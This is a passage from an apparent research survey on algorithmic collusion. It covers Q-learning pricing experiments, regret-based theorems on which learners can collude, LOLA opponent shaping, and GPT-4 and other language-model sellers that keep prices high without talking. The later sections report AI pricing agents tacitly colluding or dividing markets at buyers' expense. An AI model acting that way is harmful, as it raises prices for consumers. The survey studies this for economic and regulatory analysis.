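For g = 1.8 the threshold is 67%, and for g = 1.1 it is just under 10%. Below the threshold, the outcome depends on the starting estimates. The formula implies that coupled programs prefer to contribute about 99% of the time when g = 1.8 and they act randomly 10% of the time. Coupling also disappears if the algorithm updates its estimates for both actions at the same speed, which explains why synchronous updating lowered prices in the pricing experiment of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes.

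### The defence of genuine collusion

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, accept that programs can price high by mistake, but they trace the mistake to a particular way of experimenting. The programs of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes began with far too high an estimate of what each price would earn, which computer scientists call optimistic initialisation. Whenever a program tried a price, it earned less than estimated, so the program kept switching prices until its estimates had fallen to realistic levels. The programs in the 2020 experiment started from neutral estimates and experimented at random.

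The 2023 note compares the two methods in a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who will pay up to 2. Sellers without memory should price as close to cost as the price list allows. With random experimentation they almost always did, settling at about 1.07, but with optimistic initialisation they settled far above cost. The researchers then gave the sellers a memory of one period and varied the discount factor, which is the weight placed on future profit. Sellers with optimistic initialisation charged high prices even when that weight was almost zero. Sellers that experimented at random priced competitively when it was low and reached more than 80% of monopoly profit when it was high. Deviation tests found punishment only among the sellers that experimented at random.

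The comparison is good evidence that the two kinds of high price exist and that experimenters can tell them apart. Its one weakness is that the programs in the 2023 note may have explored too little. In the 2020 experiment, random exploration alone brought a program to each cell of its table about 20 times. Exploration fades a hundred times faster in the 2023 note, which would mean about 0.2 visits per cell for programs with memory, if the same settings applied to them. Many cells may then have stayed close to their starting values. This makes the high prices of patient sellers harder to interpret, though it does not explain why impatient sellers priced competitively.

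*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) also supports the view that the high prices are enforced. Undercutting is most tempting when demand is high, so theory predicts that a cartel will have to moderate its prices during booms. Q-learning sellers reproduced this pattern, but only if they could remember past prices. A failure to explore would not obviously produce it.

### A market with only two prices

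Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel are much more sceptical. Their *Artificial Collusion* appeared online in *Management Science* in June 2026, and a 2022 working paper with the same title contains much of the analysis. With 15 prices, the number of possible strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can check them all. The working paper allows only two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price, which leaves 256 pairs.

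Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. A seller that undercuts earns 0.368 and leaves its rival with 0.118. When both sellers are patient and rarely experiment, there are three equilibria, and in each of them both sellers use the same strategy:

- Always charge the low price.
- Grim trigger: charge the high price only if both sellers did so last period.
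- Win-stay, lose-shift: charge the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise.

Under win-stay, lose-shift, a price cut leads to one period of low prices, and then both sellers return to the high price. A seller that undercuts gains 0.030 and then loses 0.115 in the next period, so this brief punishment is enough to deter undercutting at a discount factor of 0.95. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) also found that the most successful Q-learning programs in another simple market learned win-stay, lose-shift.

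The two-price market also shows why learning takes so long. A seller gains nothing from rewarding or punishing a rival that prices at random, so the collusive equilibria do not exist at the start of training. With the settings in the working paper, grim trigger becomes an equilibrium after 6,633 periods, and win-stay, lose-shift becomes one after 12,308. Even then, programs that have learned to charge the low price can reach the high price together only if both try it in the same period. The chance of this is about 2% per period at first and falls below 0.01% by period 40,000. The programs usually need several of these coincidences, close enough together that one program does not unlearn the high price before the other has learned it.

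Of 1,000 simulations, 41% ended with both sellers using win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4% with grim triggers and 3.6% with the low price forever. The remaining 53% did not reach an equilibrium. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so a substantial part of the high pricing occurred without a collusive equilibrium.

Den Boer and co-authors conclude that Q-learning does not systematically learn to collude, by which they mean that it does not always do so. That is fair, but 43% is far too many to dismiss as accidents. Their results also count against the idea that all such collusion comes from too little exploration. When exploration faded within a few hundred periods, only 1% of simulations reached a collusive equilibrium, compared with 55% when it lasted for more than a million. But a constant 10% rate of random pricing, which never faded, led to much less collusion, and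 *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) likewise reports work in which Q-learning sellers that explored enough did not collude.

### Would a firm choose such a program?

The working paper then examines whether a profit-seeking firm would use Q-learning. In the original market, more than 99.9% of the discounted value of a seller's profits comes from the first 165 periods, and on average the programs price at random in more than 164 of them. They still earn more than competitive sellers would, but only because most of the prices on their list are above the Nash price. Choosing at random from that list earns 0.280 per period, compared with 0.223 under competition. Choosing at random from a list centred on the Nash price earns 0.172.

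A rival could also do better with a different algorithm. Den Boer and co-authors tested Exp3, a standard method that gradually favours prices that have earned high profits and does not use the rival's prices. With a discount factor of 0.9999, two Q-learning sellers each scored 0.49 on an index of discounted profit from the first period onwards. If one switched to Exp3, its score rose to 0.62 and the other's fell to 0.26. A firm that expects its rival to use Q-learning therefore has a reason not to use Q-learning itself.

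The result is weaker evidence against learned collusion than it looks. At that discount factor, only about the first 84,500 periods matter, and at the end of them the Q-learning program is still pricing at random more than 70% of the time. Exp3 was therefore beating a program that had barely begun to use what it had learned. The test shows that Q-learning makes money slowly, but not how Exp3 would do against a seller that had finished learning to collude.

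The 2026 article adds that the simulated sellers use the same algorithm, settings and list of prices, and start at the same moment. Den Boer and co-authors argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to meet these conditions. But firms that buy from the same software supplier might meet several of them without any agreement.

The working paper does not claim that algorithmic collusion is impossible. It recommends that future studies use random demand that the sellers do not know in advance, measure profit as a firm would, and let the sellers start at different times. It also recommends that a supposedly collusive program be required to do well against reasonable competitive algorithms, not only against copies of itself.

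### What a price war can prove

The two-price market also provides a counterexample to the deviation test. Suppose both sellers charge the high price unless seller A undercut seller B last period, in which case both charge the low price. If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both sellers charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. A loses money overall if its discount factor is above about 0.27, so this looks like punishment. But if B undercuts, A keeps charging the high price, so B could undercut forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. The high price is therefore not an equilibrium, but a test that forces only A to cut would miss this.

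Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars just as price cuts do. A seller that raises its price alone loses customers to its rival, so its rival has no need to deter the rise. They also found that programs sometimes settled on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and then penalised moves away from them. Epivent and Lambin accept that such behaviour can be part of an equilibrium, but it does not resemble how human cartels usually work.

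In the 2023 note, Calvano and colleagues reply that a grim trigger also punishes price rises, yet nobody doubts that it is collusive. They concede that it is puzzling for programs to learn by trial and error to punish price rises. Their reply seems right in that punishing harmless moves does not make a strategy worse at deterring harmful ones. But such punishment also makes a price war after a forced cut weaker evidence that the response has anything to do with deterrence.

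*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs, then examined their strategies with learning switched off. The basic findings were the same. When one program cut its price for one period, its rival also cut its price in nearly every pair, prices returned to their old pattern in 98% of pairs, and the cut was unprofitable in 92%.

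The return to high prices reveals little about whether they are enforced. Once learning stops, each of the 225 possible pairs of prices leads to exactly one next pair, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same final price or cycle, so these programs would return to their old prices after a price cut or any other disturbance. Training did make the return more likely and faster, since programs with randomly filled tables returned in only 70% of trials and took almost three times as long.

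A stricter test of enforcement is whether a seller could profit from any plan of undercutting, including one that anticipates the rival's reactions. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible plan against each trained program and found that it raised discounted profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one pair, at least one seller could gain from such a plan. They also paired the programs with a scripted grim-trigger seller that began by cooperating. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it and permanently ended the cooperation. Courthoud similarly found in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* that when one of two colluding algorithms was retrained alone, it learned to exploit the other.

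These figures are hard to reconcile with the 2020 experiment, where about half of the sessions reached exact equilibria and the average loss from imperfect play was only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered only single departures from the settled prices, not longer plans. They also trained their algorithms differently, with a fixed number of periods and regular restarts. When they trained five pairs under the original rules, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, though five pairs are too few to settle the matter.

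If the larger figures are right, price wars make simple undercutting unprofitable, but they cannot be the whole reason prices stay high. The programs also fail to try better plans because they have stopped experimenting.

### Both mechanisms in one trading market

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that collusion can be either enforced or a by-product of learning in the same simulated financial market, depending on how noisy the market is. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a few informed traders know what an asset is worth and decide how much of it to buy or sell. Noise traders place random orders, and a market maker sets the price after seeing the combined orders. The informed traders are Q-learning programs that can observe past prices but not each other's orders. Large informed orders push the price towards the asset's true worth, which reduces the profit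 on every unit, so collusion here means trading less aggressively.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the incentives. Suppose an asset is worth 10 more than its usual price, and each unit ordered raises the price by 1. Two competing traders would each buy 3.33 units and earn about 11.1. If both bought only 2.5 units, each would earn 12.5. A trader that cheated by buying 3.75 units while the other still bought 2.5 would earn about 14.1.

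When noise is low, the traders can sustain collusion with a trigger strategy, in which each responds to a suspiciously large price move by trading aggressively for a while. In the example, the price rises by 5 if both hold back and by 6.25 if one cheats. That difference is easy to detect if noise traders move the price by only about 0.1. If they move it by 10 in either direction, a trader can infer almost nothing from the price alone about whether the other cheated, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters cheating.

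Yet profits can also stay above the competitive level when noise is high, because of how the programs learn. A price shock of 10 changes the profit on an order of 3.33 units by about 33, but the profit on an order of 2.5 units by only 25, so larger, more aggressive orders produce the most extreme results, good and bad. After a lucky result, a program repeats the order, and later experience corrects its inflated estimate of the order's profit. After a very unlucky one, it stops placing the order, so its estimate stays too low. The programs therefore discard aggressive orders too readily (over-pruning). Because they all share this bias, they all trade cautiously, and their profits rise without any threat of retaliation.

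### Why the cause matters for the remedy

If retaliation keeps prices high, a regulator could try to make it harder, for example by limiting how quickly or how closely a program may respond to a rival's price. Such a rule would not affect the programs Banchio and Mantegazza study, which never observe their rivals. Those programs need to learn better, by experimenting more or by receiving information about what other actions would have earned. Banchio and Mantegazza show that the designer of an online market could remove the coupling by supplying enough of this information.

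Better information does not stop genuine collusion, however. According to the 2023 note by Calvano and colleagues, the synchronous programs of Asker, Fershtman and Pakes still learned to collude where genuine collusion was feasible. There is a similar difficulty in the trading market, where noisier prices would hide cheating and so weaken trigger strategies, but could also lead the programs to discard aggressive trades.

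Changing which programs face each other might lower prices whether the high prices are enforced or a by-product of learning. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched trained programs with ones they had not trained with, and kept learning switched off, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The 2020 experiment showed that new partners gradually return to high prices if learning is switched on, so a regulator would have to keep separating them.

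*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) argues that even reasonable algorithms can raise prices without threats, because a firm that adopts an algorithm commits itself to that algorithm's future responses. This contradicts the common assumption that a program which prices high without threats must be performing badly. Remedies that forbid retaliation or correct learning errors do not cover this case, since it may involve neither.

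## Which learning rules can collude and which cannot?

A simulation tests one program with one set of settings, and its results may not hold for a slightly different program. Theorists have therefore tried to prove which kinds of learning rule can keep prices high. Most of their results rely on regret, a measure of how much more an agent would have earned by acting differently.

A small market is enough to explain the ideas. Two sellers supply their products at no cost. Demand follows the logit formula with μ = 1, except that buyers must buy from one seller or the other. A seller that charges p while its rival charges r earns p ÷ (1 + e^(p − r)) per period, and the Nash price is 2. There is no finite monopoly price, because buyers never walk away. If the sellers can charge only 2, 3, 4 or 5, a seller earns:

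| Own price | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.76 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 2.19 | 2.64 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.08 | 2.00 | 2.92 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.34 | 2.50 |

### Regret and mean-based learning

External regret is what the best single action would have earned over the same periods minus what the agent earned. Suppose the rival charges 2 in half of the periods and 4 in the other half, and the seller happens to match it every time. The seller averages 1.50. If it had always charged 3, it would have averaged (0.81 + 2.19) ÷ 2, which is also 1.50. Any other fixed price would have earned less, so the seller's external regret is zero.

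Swap regret, also called internal regret, measures how much better the agent could have done by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used that action. If this seller had charged 3 in the periods when it charged 4, it would have earned 2.19 in those periods instead of 2.00, so its swap regret is about 0.10 per period.

For the exact definitions, let pₜ be the price that the seller charged in period t, and let πₜ(p) be the profit that price p would have earned in that period against the rival's actual price. After T periods:

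- External regret is the largest value of (1/T) Σ [πₜ(p) − πₜ(pₜ)] over all single prices p.
- Swap regret is the largest value of (1/T) Σ [πₜ(f(pₜ)) − πₜ(pₜ)] over all replacement rules f, where f assigns a substitute to each price on the list.

Both formulas hold the rival's past prices fixed, so neither counts the price war that a cut might have set off.

An algorithm is no-regret if its external regret per period shrinks to zero whatever the rival does, and no-swap-regret if its swap regret per period does. Every no-swap-regret algorithm is also no-regret, because swap regret covers the case where every price is replaced with the same one. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews simple ways to achieve each guarantee. Multiplicative weights, which is no-regret, gives each price a weight, raises the weight according to what the price would have earned,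 and picks prices with probability proportional to their weights. With 15 prices and a million periods, its external regret per period is at most about 0.3% of the largest possible profit per period. The bound is about 1.7% for Exp3, which uses only the profit from the price it charged. To make swap regret shrink to zero as well, a seller can run a separate no-regret algorithm for each price and combine their recommendations.

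No-regret algorithms have to randomise, because an opponent that can predict an agent's next choice can always make that choice the wrong one. This excludes the deterministic upper confidence bound algorithm, which Hansen and colleagues found could sustain high prices.

A mean-based learner rarely picks an action whose average past reward is clearly worse than another's. *Mean-based algorithms* (Durmann and Kleber, 2026) defines this using a threshold γₜ that falls towards zero over time. If the average profit from price p up to period t is more than γₜ below the average from some other price, the agent charges p in period t + 1 with probability at most γₜ. In the example, the averages are 1.50 for a price of 3, 1.38 for 2, 1.24 for 4 and 0.79 for 5. A mean-based seller would charge 3 almost all the time once γₜ had fallen below about 0.12. Multiplicative weights is mean-based if its learning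 rate is constant and the number of periods is known in advance.

### Sellers that end up near the Nash price

Nisan and Zerah (2026), in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, identify a weaker requirement that still prevents collusion. An agent need only learn to avoid actions that have almost always been worse than some alternative.

A price is δ-dominated at time t if a single other price would have earned more in all but a fraction δ of the periods so far. An agent is domination-avoiding if, for every ε > 0 and whatever its opponents do, there is some δ > 0 such that, over any sufficiently long run, the agent chooses δ-dominated prices in at most a fraction ε of periods on average.

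Their main theorem concerns iterated elimination, which removes every action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponents do, then keeps repeating this on the smaller game that remains. If all players in a finite game are domination-avoiding, the share of periods in which they play any removed action tends to zero.

In the market with four prices, elimination works as follows:

1. A price of 4 earns more than 5 against every price the rival could charge, so 5 goes.
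2. At first, 3 does not always beat 4, because 4 earns 2.92 against a rival that charges 5, and 3 earns only 2.64. With 5 gone, 3 beats 4 against every remaining price, so 4 goes.
3. Prices 2 and 3 both survive. The best reply to 2 is 2, and the best reply to 3 is 3.

This can happen without the sellers reasoning about each other. Each stops charging 5 because 4 would have done better in every period. Eventually the periods in which either seller charged 5 are a negligible part of the record. A price of 3 would then have done better than 4 in almost every period, so both sellers stop charging 4.

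Price 3 survives elimination only because the price list is so coarse. A seller that could charge 2.56 against a rival at 3 would earn 1.56 instead of 1.50. Nisan and Zerah prove that in any symmetric logit market with two sellers, elimination removes every price more than two steps of the price list away from the Nash price. Two domination-avoiding sellers therefore almost always end up within two steps of it. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, the steps are about 0.04 and the Nash price is about 1.47, so such sellers would rarely charge more than about 1.55. The Q-learning programs most often settled at 1.78.

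This broad class includes mean-based learners, no-swap-regret learners, and multiplicative weights with a gradually falling learning rate, which is not mean-based. When Nisan and Zerah simulated two standard no-regret algorithms for a million periods in the market of Calvano and colleagues, prices converged to the Nash level.

The theorem does not specify how long this takes. For two mean-based sellers of identical products, the proof in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* gives an upper limit on the number of periods that grows with k^(3k), where k is the number of prices. For 20 prices, that factor is about 10^78. Real learners can be far quicker, but Durmann and Kleber prove that when a seller sees only its own profit, γₜ cannot in general shrink faster than 1/√t. The seller therefore needs roughly four times as many periods to halve the margin at which it reliably rejects a bad price.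 A market could stay above the Nash price for a long time even if all its sellers used rules that must eventually bring prices down.

### Why low external regret is not enough

Two sellers that both alternate between 2 and 4 in step have no external regret in the market with four prices. Nisan and Zerah show that the same trick works at any price level if the list of prices is long enough. For instance, suppose that both sellers charge 3 in seven periods out of eight and 21 in the eighth. Each averages

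7/8 × 1.5 + 1/8 × 10.5 = 2.63.

A seller that switched to one fixed price could earn at most about 2.14, by charging roughly 18. At that price it would sell almost nothing when its rival charged 3 but win nearly every buyer when its rival charged 21. A fixed price near 3 would earn only about 1.70. Neither seller has any external regret, although both always charge well above the Nash price of 2.

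Swap regret detects the pattern, because replacing every price of 21 with 18 would have earned a seller about 17.1 in those periods instead of 10.5. Charging 18 also earns very slightly more than charging 21 when the rival charges 3. A domination-avoiding seller would therefore stop charging 21, and the pattern can't continue without the occasional 21.

The counterexample proves that a guarantee of no external regret does not rule out high prices. It is weaker evidence of what ordinary learners will do. A designer could build sellers that follow the pattern by programming both with the same schedule and having each switch to multiplicative weights if the other departs from it. Each algorithm would then be no-regret against any rival, but the two would have started with an agreement in their code. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) cites a result of Nadav and Piliouras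 (2010) that when all sellers are no-regret, the market price tends towards the competitive level as the number of sellers grows.

Even learners that cannot collude might still not act independently. Game theorists call a joint pattern of play a correlated equilibrium if no player has swap regret, and a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player has external regret. In both, one player's choice can carry information about another's, as it does when sellers change prices in step. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that no-swap-regret learning can't always avoid this. In some games against a broad class of opponents that adjust gradually, the players' choices keep revealing information that is worth money to them. A ban on all implicit exchange of information between algorithms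 could therefore rule out some algorithms that lead to competitive prices. But the proof relies on specially constructed games. In the logit market, where domination-avoiding sellers end up within two steps of the Nash price, there is little left for such information to improve.

### Why Q-learning escapes the theorem

Memory does not explain why some learning rules can collude and others cannot. Nisan and Zerah prove that a domination-avoiding seller is still domination-avoiding if it remembers last period's prices and runs a separate copy of its learning rule for each possible pair of prices.

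Q-learning can sustain a high price because it also counts future profit. Suppose both sellers in the market of Calvano and colleagues have charged 1.78 for a long time. Charging 1.58 would have earned either seller more in nearly every period, so a domination-avoiding seller must abandon 1.78. A Q-learning seller can keep it, because its estimate for 1.58 includes the price war that follows. It gives up the extra profit from undercutting now in return for a better situation next period. Nisan and Zerah compare this to the marshmallow test, in which a child who resists eating one sweet gets two later. Their theorem doesn't cover agents that can delay gratification in this way, so such agents may collude, and they regard this as the main limitation of their result.

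Q-learners can also collude because of faulty estimates. The players that Banchio and Mantegazza studied had no memory, but out-of-date estimates kept leading them back to contributing. A domination-avoiding player would soon stop contributing, because holding back earns more in every period. The theorem therefore excludes both foresight and faulty estimates, the two explanations for high prices that economists have debated.

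An agent that falls outside the theorem will not necessarily collude. The deep learning programs that Deng and colleagues tested also took future profit into account, and some of them priced close to the Nash level.

### High prices when only one seller minimises regret

The theorem requires every seller to be domination-avoiding. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues examine a market in which one seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm and the other, the optimiser, sets prices to profit against that algorithm. Supply costs nothing, and buyers all go to the cheaper seller and will pay at most 1. Competition would push the price almost to zero.

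Suppose the optimiser picks a price at random between 0 and 1 in every period. If the learner charges p, it wins the buyers with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. These earnings are largest at p = 0.5, so a no-regret learner comes to charge about 0.5 and earns 0.25. The optimiser wins the buyers half the time, at an average price of 0.25, and earns 0.125. Buyers pay 0.375 on average, far more than under competition, even though the optimiser never looks at the learner's prices and so cannot threaten it.

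The optimiser can do much better by choosing its price probabilities so that the learner would earn about 0.37 from any price between 0.37 and nearly 1. A small adjustment then makes a price close to 1 the learner's best choice. The optimiser undercuts that price in roughly 63% of periods and also earns about 0.37 on average. Buyers pay about 0.74, nearly three quarters of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed such distributions for up to 200 prices and found average prices above two thirds of the monopoly level. Their proofs guarantee a smaller fraction but cover any strategy that earns the optimiser at least as much as random pricing would.

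The optimiser is the player that does not minimise regret. When it prices at random and the learner charges 0.5, it earns 0.125. It would have earned almost 0.5 by always charging slightly less than the learner, so its external regret is large. Steady undercutting would still be a mistake, because the learner would respond by lowering its own price. External regret is calculated with the rival's prices held fixed, so it leaves out the profit the optimiser makes from the way the learner adjusts its prices.

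Whether a learning rule leads to competitive prices therefore depends on the rule its rival uses. In the same market, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices do become competitive if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms, and others had already proved the same for two no-swap-regret sellers. The learner and the optimiser would both pass a rule against threats. Hartline instead proposes to call a seller competitive if its swap regret vanishes, a standard that any seller can meet on its own. The optimiser fails this standard, while a learner that uses a no-swap-regret algorithm meets it. However, the standard does not distinguish a seller that deliberately commits to high prices from one that charges them out of ignorance.

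Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that both sellers are optimising. If the learner has no swap regret and the optimiser plays the best fixed distribution, neither can gain more than a negligible amount per period by switching to any other algorithm. That is correct, but it is less clear that no threats are involved. The optimiser avoids steady undercutting because the learner would lower its price in response, and a threat of retaliation would deter it in the same way. The learner cuts its price because that is profitable, but the same may be true of Q-learning programs in a price war.

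A no-regret seller can also bring prices down. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* finds that when sellers already collude, high prices are fragile if one of them defects to a no-regret strategy. The results need not conflict, because the optimiser chose its prices for a no-regret rival, while colluding sellers rely on each other to collude.

### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

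The theorem of Nisan and Zerah applies to every finite game, including those where cooperation is welcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so domination-avoiding agents that play this game repeatedly end up defecting almost all the time.

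Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning had encountered the same problem years earlier. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents on the repeated game. Each agent's policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Naive learners, which adjust their own policy as if the other's will stay the same, averaged −1.98 per round, almost the same as constant defection. They did so even though they weighted future rewards heavily (with a discount factor of 0.96) and could have played tit-for-tat.

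The alternative that Foerster and colleagues proposed, known as LOLA, takes into account that the other agent is learning too. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' policies and V₁ and V₂ for their expected long-run rewards. A naive agent changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that a naive opponent would take next:

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

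Here ∇₂V₂ is the direction of change in θ₂ that raises the opponent's reward fastest, and η is the size of the step. Because V₂ depends on θ₁, the agent can influence which way its opponent learns. The update for θ₁ is then

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

where δ is the agent's own step size. The first part is the naive update. The second multiplies how much the opponent's policy matters to the agent by how much the agent's policy alters the opponent's next step.

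An opponent facing an agent that always defects learns that cooperating only lowers its payoff. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating in every round gives the opponent −1 per round, while defecting in every round gives it a discounted average of −1.92. An agent that moves towards tit-for-tat therefore makes its opponent learn to cooperate, which benefits the agent.

Over 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to full cooperation. Their play matched tit-for-tat with probability 0.81, compared with 0.21 for naive learners. When the agents estimated the update from samples of play, they averaged −1.17. Agents did better with LOLA than with naive learning against either kind of opponent. In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent averaged −1.28 against a naive one, which averaged −1.54, while two naive agents averaged −1.99 each.

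Foerster and colleagues also tested neural network agents in the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read the other agent's policy directly, and about 60% when they had to infer it from the other agent's behaviour.

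This need for access limits how far the method's results apply to rival firms, which would not normally share the inner workings of their software. The reasoning is also flawed, because each LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is naive even when the opponent uses LOLA too. *COLA* (2022) describes this behaviour as "arrogant", because the agents expect to shape others without being shaped themselves. *LOQA* (2024) lists several later methods that try to correct this and other weaknesses.

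Foerster and colleagues did not study prices, but the two-price market of Den Boer and co-authors is also a prisoner's dilemma, with high prices as cooperation and undercutting as defection. An agent that learns to reward cooperation in one game could learn to reward high prices in the other, because the buyers are not players and their losses do not enter either seller's reward. Nisan and Zerah name traffic routing and resource sharing as settings where cooperation would be desirable, but they leave open how to design agents that cooperate there without also colluding in markets.

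## Do language models collude when they set prices without talking to each other?

A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of markets and builds its strategy by revising the numbers in its table. A language model is a large neural network trained to predict text, and its internal parameters (weights) stay fixed while it sets prices. Each period, the seller's software sends the model a prompt with instructions, recent prices and profits, and the model's notes from the previous period. The model replies with a price and new notes. Apart from some randomness in the replies, its pricing changes only because the prompt changes.

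Language models also need far less practice than Q-learners, because their training text includes discussions of competition, cartels and price wars. The main practical objection to learned collusion, that it takes hundreds of thousands of periods, therefore does not apply to them. But this prior knowledge is another possible cause of high prices, because a model trained on warnings about price wars may avoid undercutting without ever testing whether it would be profitable in that market.

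### Two sets of instructions for GPT-4

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the Q-learners in the market of Calvano and colleagues with two copies of GPT-4. They ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 and added further tests until February 2026. Each seller's prompt gave its unit cost, a price above which no customer would buy, and both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for up to 100 earlier periods. The prompt did not include the demand formula or the fact that the rival was a program.

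Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that found the monopoly price when it had a market to itself. GPT-4 found that price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters erased them after every period.

Fish and colleagues tested language models with two sets of instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each set and averaged the results over the last 50 periods.

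Prices ended above the Nash price of 1.47 under both sets of instructions. They averaged 1.69 under the second set, where profits imply a profit index of about 0.55. Prices were clearly higher under the first set, sometimes above the monopoly price of 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The second set contained no new information about demand. When Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting increases sales, GPT-4 answered yes 20 times out of 20 under either set.

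In 2025, Fish and colleagues also changed the second instructions to say that earlier profit is always better than later profit. In theory, this should make collusion harder to sustain, but the average price stayed at 1.69, and the models' plans mentioned price wars more often. Neves and Bussmann (2026) found in *Smart Agent Based Modelling with LLMs* that simulated duopolies gave different results in English and Portuguese.

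Two sellers earned more together when both had the first instructions than when both had the second. When each had different instructions, both still charged more than the Nash price, but the seller with the second instructions charged less and earned more than its rival.

GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, showed the same tendency, but more weakly. Under the first instructions, its prices averaged 1.79 and its profit index was about 0.43 (0.60 in the median run).

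### Price wars in the models' plans

The models' written plans give some evidence about why prices stayed high. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences. Of these, 239 mentioned a price war, and a text classifier labeled 221 of those as being about avoiding one. Such sentences were more common under the first instructions, which also led to higher prices.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the sentences in its plans affected prices. They reset each run to an early period, replaced one seller's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the notes in both cases, so that step cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions. The sentences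 did affect prices, but the changes were small next to the monopoly markup of 0.92.

Fish and colleagues also measured how sellers responded to each other's prices. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, a seller's price in the next period was about 0.010 lower under the first instructions and about 0.002 lower under the second. Because sellers also tended to stay near their own last price, the reduction faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues interpret this pattern as reward and punishment.

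However, the measured response looks too weak to enforce a high price. Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.58. Under the first instructions, the estimates imply that the other would eventually lower its price by only 0.04, to 1.74. The undercutting seller would then earn 0.338 per period, up from 0.323. Competitive sellers also tend to lower their prices when a rival does, so a price cut in response is not necessarily punishment. The averages may hide stronger reactions to large cuts. Fish and colleagues did not test this by forcing a large cut, though others have since run deviation tests on their protocol. Based on the evidence from GPT-4, the expectation of a price war may do more to keep prices high than actual retaliation does.

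### Auctions and divided markets

In March 2024, Fish and colleagues also had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both. The higher bidder won and paid its own bid, so competition should push bids up to the item's full value. When the instructions stressed the savings from lower bids, each bidder's profit averaged 11.5% of that value, which implies that the winner paid about 77% of it. When they stressed the better chance of winning with higher bids, the average profit was only 0.6%. The wording determined whether the bidders competed at all, while in the pricing market it only changed how far prices rose.

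Sellers can also restrict competition by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), Lin and co-authors had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 run firms that repeatedly chose how much of two goods to produce. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than its rival. Without exchanging messages, each firm withdrew from the good its rival made more cheaply. Competitors with different costs should specialise somewhat even without colluding, so the evidence of collusion is how completely the firms withdrew.

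*Institutional AI* (2026) repeated this experiment with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pairs of models from different companies divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

### Sellers that differ in patience or information

Two real firms would seldom have identical goals and information. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, began with a theoretical model of two sellers that use grim triggers. Let D be the profit from undercutting, C the profit from colluding, N the profit under competition, and ρ the probability that the rival detects a cut. A seller keeps to the high price if its discount factor is at least

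(D − C) ÷ [D − C + ρ(C − N)]

In the earlier example, with profits of 14, 10 and 6, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the rival detects only half of all price cuts, and to 0.8 if it detects a quarter. Both sellers must meet their own thresholds, so collusion ends if either seller is impatient or cannot see its rival's prices.

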